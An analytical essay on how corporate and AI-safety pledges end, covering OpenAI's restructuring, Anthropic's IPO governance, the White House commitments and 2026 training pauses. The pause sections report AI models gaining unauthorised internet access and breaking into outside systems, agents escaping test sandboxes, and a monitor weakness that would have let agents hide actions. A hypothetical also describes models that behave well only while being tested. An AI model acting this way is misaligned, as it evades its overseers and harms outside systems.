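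Such a time limit favors a company that changes gradually. A donor who sued in 2019 would have heard that the nonprofit was still in charge and had capped investors' returns, so the harm was only a guess. By 2024 the harm was easier to see, but the deadline for suing over the first steps had passed. The largest step, the removal of the cap, came more than a year after Musk filed his case. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a claim, which is one reason an official can respond to gradual change better than a donor can.

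Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No decision on such an appeal appears to have become public by December 2026. His company xAI appealed to the same court in the summer, but in a separate trade secrets case. So OpenAI has won, but no court has ruled on whether it was free to change its structure as it did.

### Misled customers

Customers can't enforce a charity's purpose, but the law protects them from deception. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statement is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It has often applied this rule to promises about personal data.

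In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Toysmart, a bankrupt online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' details and then offered them for sale. The FTC treated the promise as binding on the sale even though the bankruptcy had changed who would control the data. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which had rewritten its privacy policy so that it could rent out details it had collected under an earlier promise not to do so. Gateway had revised the policy openly, but the FTC objected to applying the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. Both companies settled.

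These cases would help a customer who had handed over something valuable because of a pledge. They would help much less with OpenAI's cap, because few people choose a chatbot based on how much its investors can earn. They would apply better to a safety pledge, since a hospital or a bank might buy from one developer because it promised more testing than another. Even then, the FTC would have to show that the statement was misleading when the company made or repeated it. A company that sincerely promises something and later changes its mind hasn't obviously deceived anyone.

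Customers also can't sue under the FTC's own statute, though state laws sometimes let them. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court let an activist who had lost nothing continue his case over Nike's public statements about working conditions at its suppliers. Nike later settled. In 2004 California's voters changed the law, and a private claimant must now have lost money or property. This excludes most beneficiaries of a corporate pledge, who have usually bought nothing.

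### Misled investors

Investors can sue over a false or misleading statement if it would matter to a reasonable investor. Someone who buys shares on the stock market generally has to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that the falsehood caused a loss. People who buy shares in an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public, have less to prove. If the offering documents contain such a statement, these buyers usually don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or that they relied on it.

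A company may argue, among other defenses, that its statement was too vague to mislead anyone. In 2017, the Ninth Circuit rejected claims by Hewlett-Packard shareholders, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code, because such a code is a statement of aspirations and not a guarantee that everyone will follow it. A court would probably treat "we put humanity first" the same way, but it might not treat "we will test every model for 60 days before release" as too vague.

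The company may also argue that its statement was **forward-looking**, like the patent pledge Moderna listed among its predictions. The 1995 law that protects such statements doesn't apply to an initial public offering, although courts may still take clear warnings into account. Finally, it may point out that the promise was **openly revisable**. An investor who has read "we may change this policy at any time" can hardly claim that the change was a surprise. But that wording doesn't excuse a company that breaks the current version while claiming to follow it.

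Even without these defences, securities law would be an awkward way to enforce a pledge, because it compensates investors for falls in the share price. If an AI developer drops a costly safety promise and its shares rise, the people the promise was meant to protect may be worse off, but no shareholder has lost anything. An investor is more likely to have a claim if the broken promise leads to an accident and the shares then fall, but by then the harm has happened.

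### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic, also a Delaware public benefit corporation, built its promises into its structure before it sold shares to the public. It filed its offering documents on 26 October 2026 and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, after raising $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

#### The stock pledge

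A week before the filing, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The offering price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, which would make that stake worth about $75 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported that roughly 20% of the shares are meant for public purposes, counting the fund, the founders' pledge to donate 80% of their equity, and a scheme that matches employees' donations.

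According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board can add another 2% of the shares to the fund "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline". Anthropic hadn't disclosed the baseline when it made the announcement, and the formula can be read in two ways. If each 50% increase builds on the last, a company worth ten times the baseline would have passed five thresholds, and the fund could hold 15% of the shares. If each increase is half of the original baseline, the company would have passed eighteen thresholds, and the fund could hold 41%. Anthropic promised to publish the thresholds in the coming months.

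Like OpenAI's old cap, this schedule would direct a larger share to the public as the company became more valuable. But OpenAI's nonprofit was automatically entitled to returns above the cap, while Anthropic's board can decide each time to add nothing.

The fund's legal form also leaves Anthropic in control. Anthropic set it up as a wholly owned limited liability company so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as donations to charities and direct payments to groups of people. Because Anthropic owns the fund, an attorney general would probably have no charitable assets to protect until the fund had given something away. By contrast, an attorney general can act if the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, which is a charity, misuse the shares it holds. Anthropic ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political donations, but it didn't explain how anyone outside the company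 could enforce that.

#### The trust and the seventh seat

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep the company to its mission. It has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust holds a special Class T share that carries no right to profits but "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

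The word "generally" allows for an important exception. The trust fills three of the board's seven seats by itself and the other shareholders fill three, according to an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The trust would therefore have a majority only if the founders accepted its nominee.

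If the two sides couldn't agree, the seventh seat might stay empty. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive could break a tied vote under the charter in force before the listing. If that rule survived the listing, an empty seat would favour the founders, because Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is one of them.

The trust also has no direct way to stop a product or dismiss the chief executive. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to remove them, and might be unable to remove a majority. Removing directors is a slow way to resolve a dispute over a model due for release the following week.

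The trust's own security is harder to judge. Before the listing, converting its share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders, but the agreement governing the trust wasn't public. loops presumed that the agreement let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. The newsletter writer thezvi, who read the filing closely, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if they act with employees, who hold a special class of votes.

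#### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven co-founders control another special share, Class F, through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many other shares exist, and like Class T it has no right to profits. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use it. While all seven remain, any four of them can outvote all other shareholders combined.

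Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share that carries this power will disappear, and the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Only one group would face election each year, so a buyer who acquired most of the ordinary shares couldn't replace all the directors at a single meeting. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once the Class F share is gone.

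Outsiders should be able to tell more easily whether the founders have left than whether a pandemic has ended. But the founders largely control when they leave, because they can stay as long as they are willing and able. They were young enough in 2026 that the share could last for decades. If the founders are more committed to safety than investors would be, this protects the mission, and Anthropic argues that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of it. But nobody outside the company chose them, and the share would protect them equally if their commitment to safety weakened.

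#### What the prospectus leaves open

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that Anthropic warned investors its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. The company might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for its mission, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. These warnings give Anthropic a good defence against a shareholder who later complains that safety cost too much.

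The structure gives much less help to someone who thinks Anthropic is neglecting safety. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Delaware law lets shareholders sue over the balance the directors strike if together they own at least 2% of the company or, once it is listed, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares. The people the mission is meant to benefit have no such right to sue, and a court is unlikely to overturn a balance that informed directors struck honestly.

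Anthropic also planned for the loss of the trust's share, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to The Standard, directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit even if someone with no commitment to the mission took control of that share. But they would answer to different people about what those provisions require.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" in training and releasing its systems to be confident that they were safe. He wrote that it would not "bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic itself judges whether it has met this condition. thezvi took from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow the pace of AI development on its own and considers any wider slowdown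 a matter for the whole industry. The two positions are compatible, because a company can delay an unsafe model and still keep up with its rivals. An investor who complained that Anthropic had rushed a release would need to have lost money and would have to prove that the company wasn't confident the system was safe.

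## AI safety commitments that end by date, by new law or by the developer's own judgement

Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary leaves Anthropic to decide how long that is. AI developers have tied other safety promises to a new law, a date or the behaviour of their competitors. Enough time has passed to see what happened to several of these promises.

### Promises that wait for a law

Seven companies signed the White House's AI commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to label AI-generated content, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

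These commitments were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A commitment can also stop having any effect if it no longer covers anything a company makes. Wang and colleagues record that the July version applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover every leading model released since. If it means the frontier on the day of release, a company that always stays slightly behind the leader never has to test anything. The September version removed that problem by comparing each new model with the same company's most advanced one.

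The scoring study by Wang and colleagues is the best account of what the signatories did. It uses 30 yes-or-no questions with wording taken from the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats.

Scores varied widely around the average of 53%, with OpenAI at 83% (25 of the 30 points) and Apple at 13% (four points). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places with at least 60% each. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, though not necessarily because companies improve the longer they are committed. The early signatories included most of the largest AI developers, which had the most to report, and Apple had been signed up for only five months when the study stopped collecting evidence.

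Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, an area with three questions. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero, and together they earned about eight of 15 possible points. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so the commitment barely applies to them.

The study can't show whether signing changed anything, because nobody had scored the companies beforehand. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show which actions they wouldn't have taken otherwise.

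#### Half a law

Suppose a law now covers 15 of the 30 items. A company that wants to drop the rest could claim that the law deals with substantially the same issues, so all its commitments have expired. A critic could reply that half is not substantially the same, so all of them continue. Alternatively, each commitment could end separately when a law covers its subject. This last reading fits the purpose best, because every item stays covered by either a commitment or a law. But the White House text treats the commitments as a group, so the critic seems to have the better case.

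California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has already raised the question of whether a new law ends the commitments. It requires large AI developers to publish safety policies and, as Transformer's *OpenAI's descent into slop* notes, to follow them. The law overlaps with the commitments on public reporting and partly with those on testing and security, but it doesn't require companies to label content or work on climate change. It also exempts smaller developers, so even if it ended the commitments for OpenAI, it might leave them in force for a smaller signatory such as Stability AI.

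Other laws may come to cover more of the 2023 commitments. By October 2026 several states had passed laws on transparency and incident reporting, Illinois required safety audits, and Congress was considering a bill called the FRONTIER Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If that continues, the commitments could lose their purpose piece by piece, with no clear end date. No signatory appears to have announced that a law has released it from its commitments.

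Anthropic has kept its voluntary promises separate from its legal duties. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other rules. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that describes its view of best practice, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it. The compliance framework covers some risks for which the voluntary policy sets no thresholds, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. California can fine a developer that breaks its published compliance framework. Nobody can fine Anthropic merely for breaking the voluntary policy, although a customer or investor whom it misled might have a claim.

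#### A law that goes away

The 2023 wording also does not cover repeal. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order. Wang and colleagues point out that the voluntary commitments survived. But if a company had decided in 2023 that the order replaced its promise to share information about risks, it would have had neither a legal duty nor a promise after January 2025.

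A promise that lasts "until" regulations come into force normally ends when they do, and nothing in the wording revives it if a later government repeals them. A company could avoid this by promising to follow its commitments whenever no equivalent law is in force, so that a law would suspend the promise instead of ending it. The 2023 drafters expected more regulation, which may be why they didn't provide for its repeal.

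### The 2026 Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the first round in 2023, did not sign the accord.

The Accord, which is one page long plus signatures, calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and attempts to get into other people's systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

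According to Crowell & Moring, the Accord suggests only, on legislation, that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, adds that the companies committed to the measures regardless. Neither account mentions an end date.

If that is the whole Accord, a new law would not release the companies from it, whereas under the 2023 wording it would have. There would also be no dispute over whether a partial law was enough to end the commitments. However, a promise with no ending condition can still end if the companies retract, amend or neglect it. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but outsiders cannot enforce a moral obligation in court, and a later president may have no interest in reminding the companies of it.

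The Accord is more specific about checking than the 2023 commitments. It requires an outside auditor and names the people who should receive the findings, all of whom work for the company or sit on its board. Neither account mentions a duty to publish the auditor's conclusions, so a researcher repeating the 2025 scoring exercise might again have to rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

### A fifth of the computing power, for four years

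In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team for "superalignment", meaning research on how people can keep control of AI systems much more capable than themselves. It gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date". The promise looks unusually firm because it included a number and a date and did not depend on action by rivals or regulators.

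OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow with the company. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, that fifth would be only 2.5% of the total by July 2026. OpenAI also never explained whether the team could use the full fifth throughout the four years, or whether the fifth was a total to use over the period. On the second reading, OpenAI could give the team nothing for three years and still meet the pledge in the fourth.

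The team lasted ten months. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts that OpenAI then disbanded the team. Citing people familiar with the team, Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20%.

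By its own terms, OpenAI's promise runs until July 2027. The company never announced a withdrawal, so this is closest to a silent lapse. OpenAI could still claim that safety research elsewhere in the company counts towards the total. In August 2026 it estimated that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. But this monitoring is a safeguard for current systems, and OpenAI had promised research on far more capable ones.

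The fixed date did little good here because only OpenAI's own employees could see how much computing power the team was using, and they could do little more than resign. If OpenAI had instead promised money for a public project, an auditor could at least have inspected the invoices.

A promise to a team also depends on the team staying in place. Obsolete reports that OpenAI removed one head of its Preparedness team, which worked on catastrophic risks, without a public announcement, and that his successor later stepped down quietly. By then OpenAI had spread the work across several teams and put a committee in charge of governance. There may be good management reasons for that, but it makes an earlier promise harder to trace because no single person remains responsible for checking whether the company has kept it.

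### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details would depend on the case, but the charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI was concerned that a race in the final stages would leave no time for precautions.

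To act on this clause, OpenAI's leaders would have to conclude that a competitor had good values, took safety seriously and was likely to succeed soon. They would then have to inform investors who had bought shares expecting OpenAI to win. The clause also applies only if the other project gets close "before we do", so it has no effect when several developers are roughly level. OpenAI appears never to have invoked it.

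OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models. Under the second version, published in April 2025, if a competitor develops or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". The AI Downside describes the clause as permission to lower standards if a competitor ships first, which leaves out all of these limits. The limits are real, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and it could meet the last one by being only slightly safer than a reckless competitor.

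OpenAI did not use the clause in August 2026, when it found that its unreleased model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It slowed work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A week later Anthropic, its closest competitor, said that its own most capable models needed no pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's decision to slow down counts against the view that a company will always use a competitor as an excuse, although the clause may not have been available, since it requires a competitor with a dangerous system and poor safeguards. OpenAI also announced that month that it would revise the framework, so the clause may change or be removed.

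#### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will deal with catastrophic risks from its models. The first version, in September 2023, divided models into levels of danger and required stronger protections at each level. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its protections were no longer sufficient for its models. Anthropic itself would judge when it had met its own requirements and could resume.

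It also had an exception for competitors, which grew with each rewrite.

| Document | What another developer has to do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Come close to AGI first, with good values and attention to safety | OpenAI stops competing and helps |
| Preparedness Framework, second version, 2025 | Develop or release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, but must announce it and stay more protective |
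| Responsible Scaling Policy, first version, 2023 | Act so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | Anthropic may loosen its limits, in consultation with governments |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, second version, 2024 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards, but must acknowledge the risk and press for regulation |
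| Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, 2026 | Stay level with Anthropic or close behind | Anthropic no longer has to pause |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This applies however careful the competitor is. Since several developers have usually been close to one another, the change removed most of the pledge. The July 2026 summary of voluntary commitments by Anthropic describes no later update.

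In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. In these reports it explains its decisions about whether to continue developing and releasing the models. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the reports, and independent outsiders can review them. Readers can see why Anthropic decided to continue, but they can't point to a result that would oblige it to stop.

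Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company would not make the world safer. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their influence and the ability to study the most advanced systems. It had also hoped in 2023 that other companies would adopt similar policies and that governments would turn them into law, but national regulation in the United States had not followed. Some of the protections it had set for future models, such as security against the most capable states, were probably beyond any company acting alone.

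The argument that Anthropic does more good by continuing than by pausing depends on how much its presence at the frontier makes all developers safer. Suppose there are four frontier developers, and each one's systems have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If only Anthropic stops, it falls to 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. To do more good by continuing, Anthropic would have to reduce the risk from each of the four developers by roughly a quarter, from 5% to below about 3.8%, through published research, better standards or pressure on competitors.

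The figures are invented, and the answer changes if the risks aren't independent. If all four companies are building much the same system with much the same flaw, three of them are about as likely to cause the catastrophe as four, so a pause by one barely reduces the risk and Anthropic's argument is at its strongest. The argument is weakest if accidents come mostly from how each company runs its own laboratory, because a laboratory that has stopped training can't have a training accident.

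Critics instead questioned how anyone would know when to stop. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, told Time that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. A company that reaches a fixed threshold has to make a decision then, while one that reports every few months can conclude each time that the risk is only slightly higher than in the last report.

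Another fair objection is that competition wasn't a new circumstance. Anthropic had expected it from the start, so earlier versions of the policy contained exceptions for it. A pledge to pause is most useful when pausing would do the company the most commercial harm, which is when competitors are close. If the pledge lapses then, it binds Anthropic mainly when a pause would do it little harm. Anthropic can reply that a narrower promise it means to keep is better than a broad one it expects to break, and that it changed the policy openly. That is a good defence of its honesty, but employees or customers who had chosen Anthropic because of the pledge still lost what they had been promised.

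After dropping the pledge, Anthropic could still pause training, but it alone decided whether and when to do so. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that by early September 2026 the company had stopped some of its training after its own models broke into outside systems. Less than three weeks earlier, it had said that its most capable models needed no pause.

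If competition makes pausing alone harmful to a developer or useless, developers could agree to pause together. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in August for tools to coordinate the pace of development between companies and countries. But Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A company that agrees with its competitors to pause may therefore face a lawsuit.

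### Pausing until the developer is confident

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its research models gained unauthorised internet access. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). It had already paused some training that summer, and it expected to have to pause again as the technology developed.

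This condition is loose, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met. OpenAI had to be confident only that it had additional safeguards, not that they were adequate. Almost any sincere improvement would have met the condition as literally worded. In another statement that month, OpenAI set a stricter standard, promising to slow or stop whenever it found that continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". That promise would still apply after any particular pause, but OpenAI alone decides which risks are acceptable.

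OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. By OpenAI's count, the pause had lasted 11 days. The public had known about it since 25 September, so training was running for 22 of the 28 days in which outsiders believed it had stopped. A member of Congress or a competitor who took the pause into account in mid-October would have been relying on a pause that had already ended. OpenAI also signed the White House Accord during the pause, two days before training restarted.

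#### What OpenAI said had changed

OpenAI said it had cut the training environments off from the live internet, strengthened the barriers between systems, and improved its ability to notice and stop unwanted behaviour. It tested these changes by having teams of AI agents try to break out. In some cases the agents succeeded by finding flaws nobody had known about. OpenAI said it had repaired these and told the makers of the affected software.

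OpenAI had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune. This does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) notes that the assessment was OpenAI's own, and that the company considered the protections sufficient to resume but accepted that future models might find other gaps.

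#### What outsiders had checked

Two nonprofit evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system before the September pause, but they did not check the safeguards that OpenAI relied on when it resumed. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, using OpenAI's internal code and documents and interviews with some of its technical staff. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

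OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive material. The evaluators expected more openness in future reviews.

They published that summary on 22 October, the day before OpenAI announced that training had resumed. The review covered a system two months older than the pause, so it did not approve the restart, though someone who read the two stories together might easily think it did. No outside body is known to have tested the new arrangements before training resumed.

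The same thing had happened with an earlier model, GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute found a way around its safeguards, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly test the final version, and concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word for the fix. In both cases outsiders could find faults but not confirm the repairs. This is a problem for any pledge that ends when the safeguards are good enough, because the ending depends on the repairs.

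Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a definition of accountability with three requirements: outsiders can see what an organisation does, an independent body can make it explain itself, and that body can impose consequences. OpenAI gave the public some information, though late, but it explained itself by choice, and nobody could have ordered it to keep training paused. Rost describes developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six he compares, though he cautions that his ratings are one person's judgement.

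Observers had already disagreed about how significant such pauses were. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge dismissed OpenAI's August announcement as "safety by press release" and questioned whether companies' own safeguards can be enough without government supervision. The analyst Zvi Mowshowitz was very happy to see the pause but said the details and follow-through mattered, as tbreak reported. Both reactions seem reasonable. The August pause was more than publicity, since the stronger security behind it had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

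### Lower danger or higher cost

That cost also makes a restart harder to interpret. A company may resume because the danger has fallen or because waiting has become too expensive, and it would announce "we are now confident" either way. The incentive model described earlier also applies, because each week of waiting raises the gain from ending a pause, while outsiders remain unlikely to prove that it ended too soon.

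One way to tell whether a developer ended a commitment because the danger fell or because the burden of keeping it grew is to look at what changed in the meantime. If the danger fell, there should be a repair, a test result or a new fact about the model. If the burden grew, the changes will be in competitors' releases, the company's finances or its plans. Anthropic was fairly open that its change in February was mostly about the burden. It didn't claim that its models had become less dangerous since 2023, and they had plainly become more capable. It argued that the pause would no longer improve safety enough to justify the burden. That is a more respectable reason than simple impatience, but it still depends on how burdensome the pause is, because a pause with no burden would be worth keeping even if it did only a little good.

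OpenAI's restart in October looks more like a response to lower danger. The company described specific flaws and repairs, and it kept some of the burdensome restrictions after resuming, including training without live internet access. A company that was only tired of waiting would have been tempted to return to its old methods. But 11 days is a short time to rebuild security, and almost all the evidence comes from OpenAI.

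OpenAI's 2023 computing promise fits neither description. Nobody at OpenAI claimed that the problem of controlling superhuman systems had been solved, and the company never publicly argued that the research had become too expensive. OpenAI seems to have come to value other uses of the same chips more, a change it did not have to announce.

A company also gives better evidence of safety if it publishes its tests before its safeguards pass them. If OpenAI had listed the tests on 25 September and its safeguards had passed them by 1 October, that would have been fairly good evidence that the danger had fallen. The list of repairs it published three weeks after the restart is weaker evidence, because OpenAI already knew which repairs it had made when it wrote the list.

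## How a pledge should end: the arguments tested

OpenAI decided for itself when to end its September pause, as its promise allowed. Some people think a company should never have that power over its own pledge, and others think nobody else knows enough to use it. Most of the disagreement is over whether a pledge should be irrevocable, end on a fixed date, end on an outside trigger, or end when the promisor decides it should.

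### "A pledge should be irrevocable"

An irrevocable pledge can still expire, but the promisor can't withdraw it before then. The argument runs:

1. People should be able to rely on a company's public promise when they decide what to build, buy or permit.
2. They can't rely on a promise that the company may withdraw whenever it likes.
3. So a company should not be able to withdraw a pledge.

One objection to the first premise is that most beneficiaries never rely on a pledge. A patient who buys a medicine at cost saves money even if she made no plans around the price. If the company withdraws the offer, she is no worse off than if it had never made one. But a lot of reliance goes unrecorded. A health ministry may stop looking for a second supplier because of a pledge, or a legislator may drop a bill because companies have promised to behave, and neither is likely to record the reason.

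The second premise is too strong as stated, because people often rely on revocable arrangements. Tenants, for example, furnish flats even when the landlord can end the lease with two months' notice. A defender of the premise can reply that two months is enough for a tenant who can move out in that time, but a manufacturer that has built a factory may need years to recover its money.

Even if both premises are true, they don't show that a pledge should be irrevocable. Suppose a developer promises to run a certain safety test before every release, and researchers later find that models can recognise the test and behave well only while taking it. An irrevocable promise would oblige the company to keep running a useless test. The company could add a better test and keep running the old one, but some outdated promises are expensive to keep. The premises support the narrower conclusion that a company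 shouldn't be able to withdraw a pledge from people who have acted on it until those people have had time to recover what they spent.

### "It should end on a fixed date"

1. Neither side can influence a date, or argue about whether it has arrived.
2. The reasons for a pledge usually weaken with time.
3. If the date turns out to be too early, the sides can extend it.
4. So a pledge should end on a fixed date.

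A company can't move the expiry date, but it may gain by delivering late. The EU's contract with AstraZeneca removed that incentive by tying the price to the doses ordered, so the first premise still holds if the pledge is better drafted.

The second premise has the most research behind it, though the research is about company founders. In a dual-class company, the founders keep shares with extra votes, often ten each, while the public buys shares with one. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, found that about 35% of companies listing in the United States in 2025 had unequal votes, up from about 10% in 2000. Some of these companies have a sunset clause that makes all votes equal on a set date or after a set event. A founder loses power when the clause takes effect, whereas the maker of a pledge usually gains something when the pledge ends. But in both cases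 a date has to serve as a proxy for when the arrangement stops being useful.

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 that a founder's extra votes should expire. Those votes let a founder pursue an unusual plan without interference, but the benefit fades over time, and by then the founder has often sold many shares while keeping most of the votes. They call the gap between votes and ownership the "wedge". As it widens, a founder who runs the company for personal benefit bears less of the loss and has less reason to give up control voluntarily.

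#### What the studies measured

Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), in *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, compared US companies from 1980 to 2019. Dual-class companies had higher valuations than others when they listed, but the advantage tended to disappear as they aged. This could partly reflect differences between the companies that choose each structure.

In *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026) reduced that problem by studying companies that switched. Between 1971 and 2022, about 230 companies adopted extra votes and about 350 abolished them. The researchers compared each group with companies that kept their existing structure, using Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. In the year a company adopted extra votes, its q rose by 0.21 relative to the comparison group. Most of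 this gain remained after five years, but almost none after ten. The companies also produced more patents, and that increase lasted.

Investors' reactions followed a similar pattern. When a company aged 12 years or less announced that it would adopt extra votes, its shares rose an average of 2.9% more than expected. For older companies the reaction was 3.5 percentage points lower, and so slightly negative.

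These results support a time limit, but Kim and colleagues also found a possible drawback. When companies without a sunset clause abolished extra votes, their valuations fell for a while. Companies with a sunset clause showed no such fall. The researchers suggest that founders subject to a sunset clause had invested less in the company all along because they expected to lose control. A simpler explanation is that investors knew the extra votes would end, so the share price already reflected it. If the researchers are right, a company that knows its pledge will end soon may also invest less in fulfilling it, for example by not building the factory it would need to supply everyone at cost.

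Other evidence is mixed. *Dual-Class Shares and Firm Valuation* (Lel, Netter and colleagues, 2025) found that share returns across the market rose when regulatory events made dual-class structures less likely. Adams and Ferreira reviewed the literature and still consider it inconclusive. They found no evidence that chief executives stay longer at dual-class companies, which counts against the view that extra votes mainly keep founders in their jobs. The benefits seem fairly likely to fade on average, but an average doesn't provide the right expiry date for a particular company.

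Fisch and Solomon (2019) make this objection in *The Problem of Sunsets*. The time limits they found ranged from three to twenty years and seemed to have little to do with the founders. Workday, a software company, chose twenty years when its founders were 71 and 46. They also repeat law professor John Coffee's warning that a date creates a "sharp cliff", giving founders more reason to use their control for personal gain as the date approaches.

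#### Extending the date

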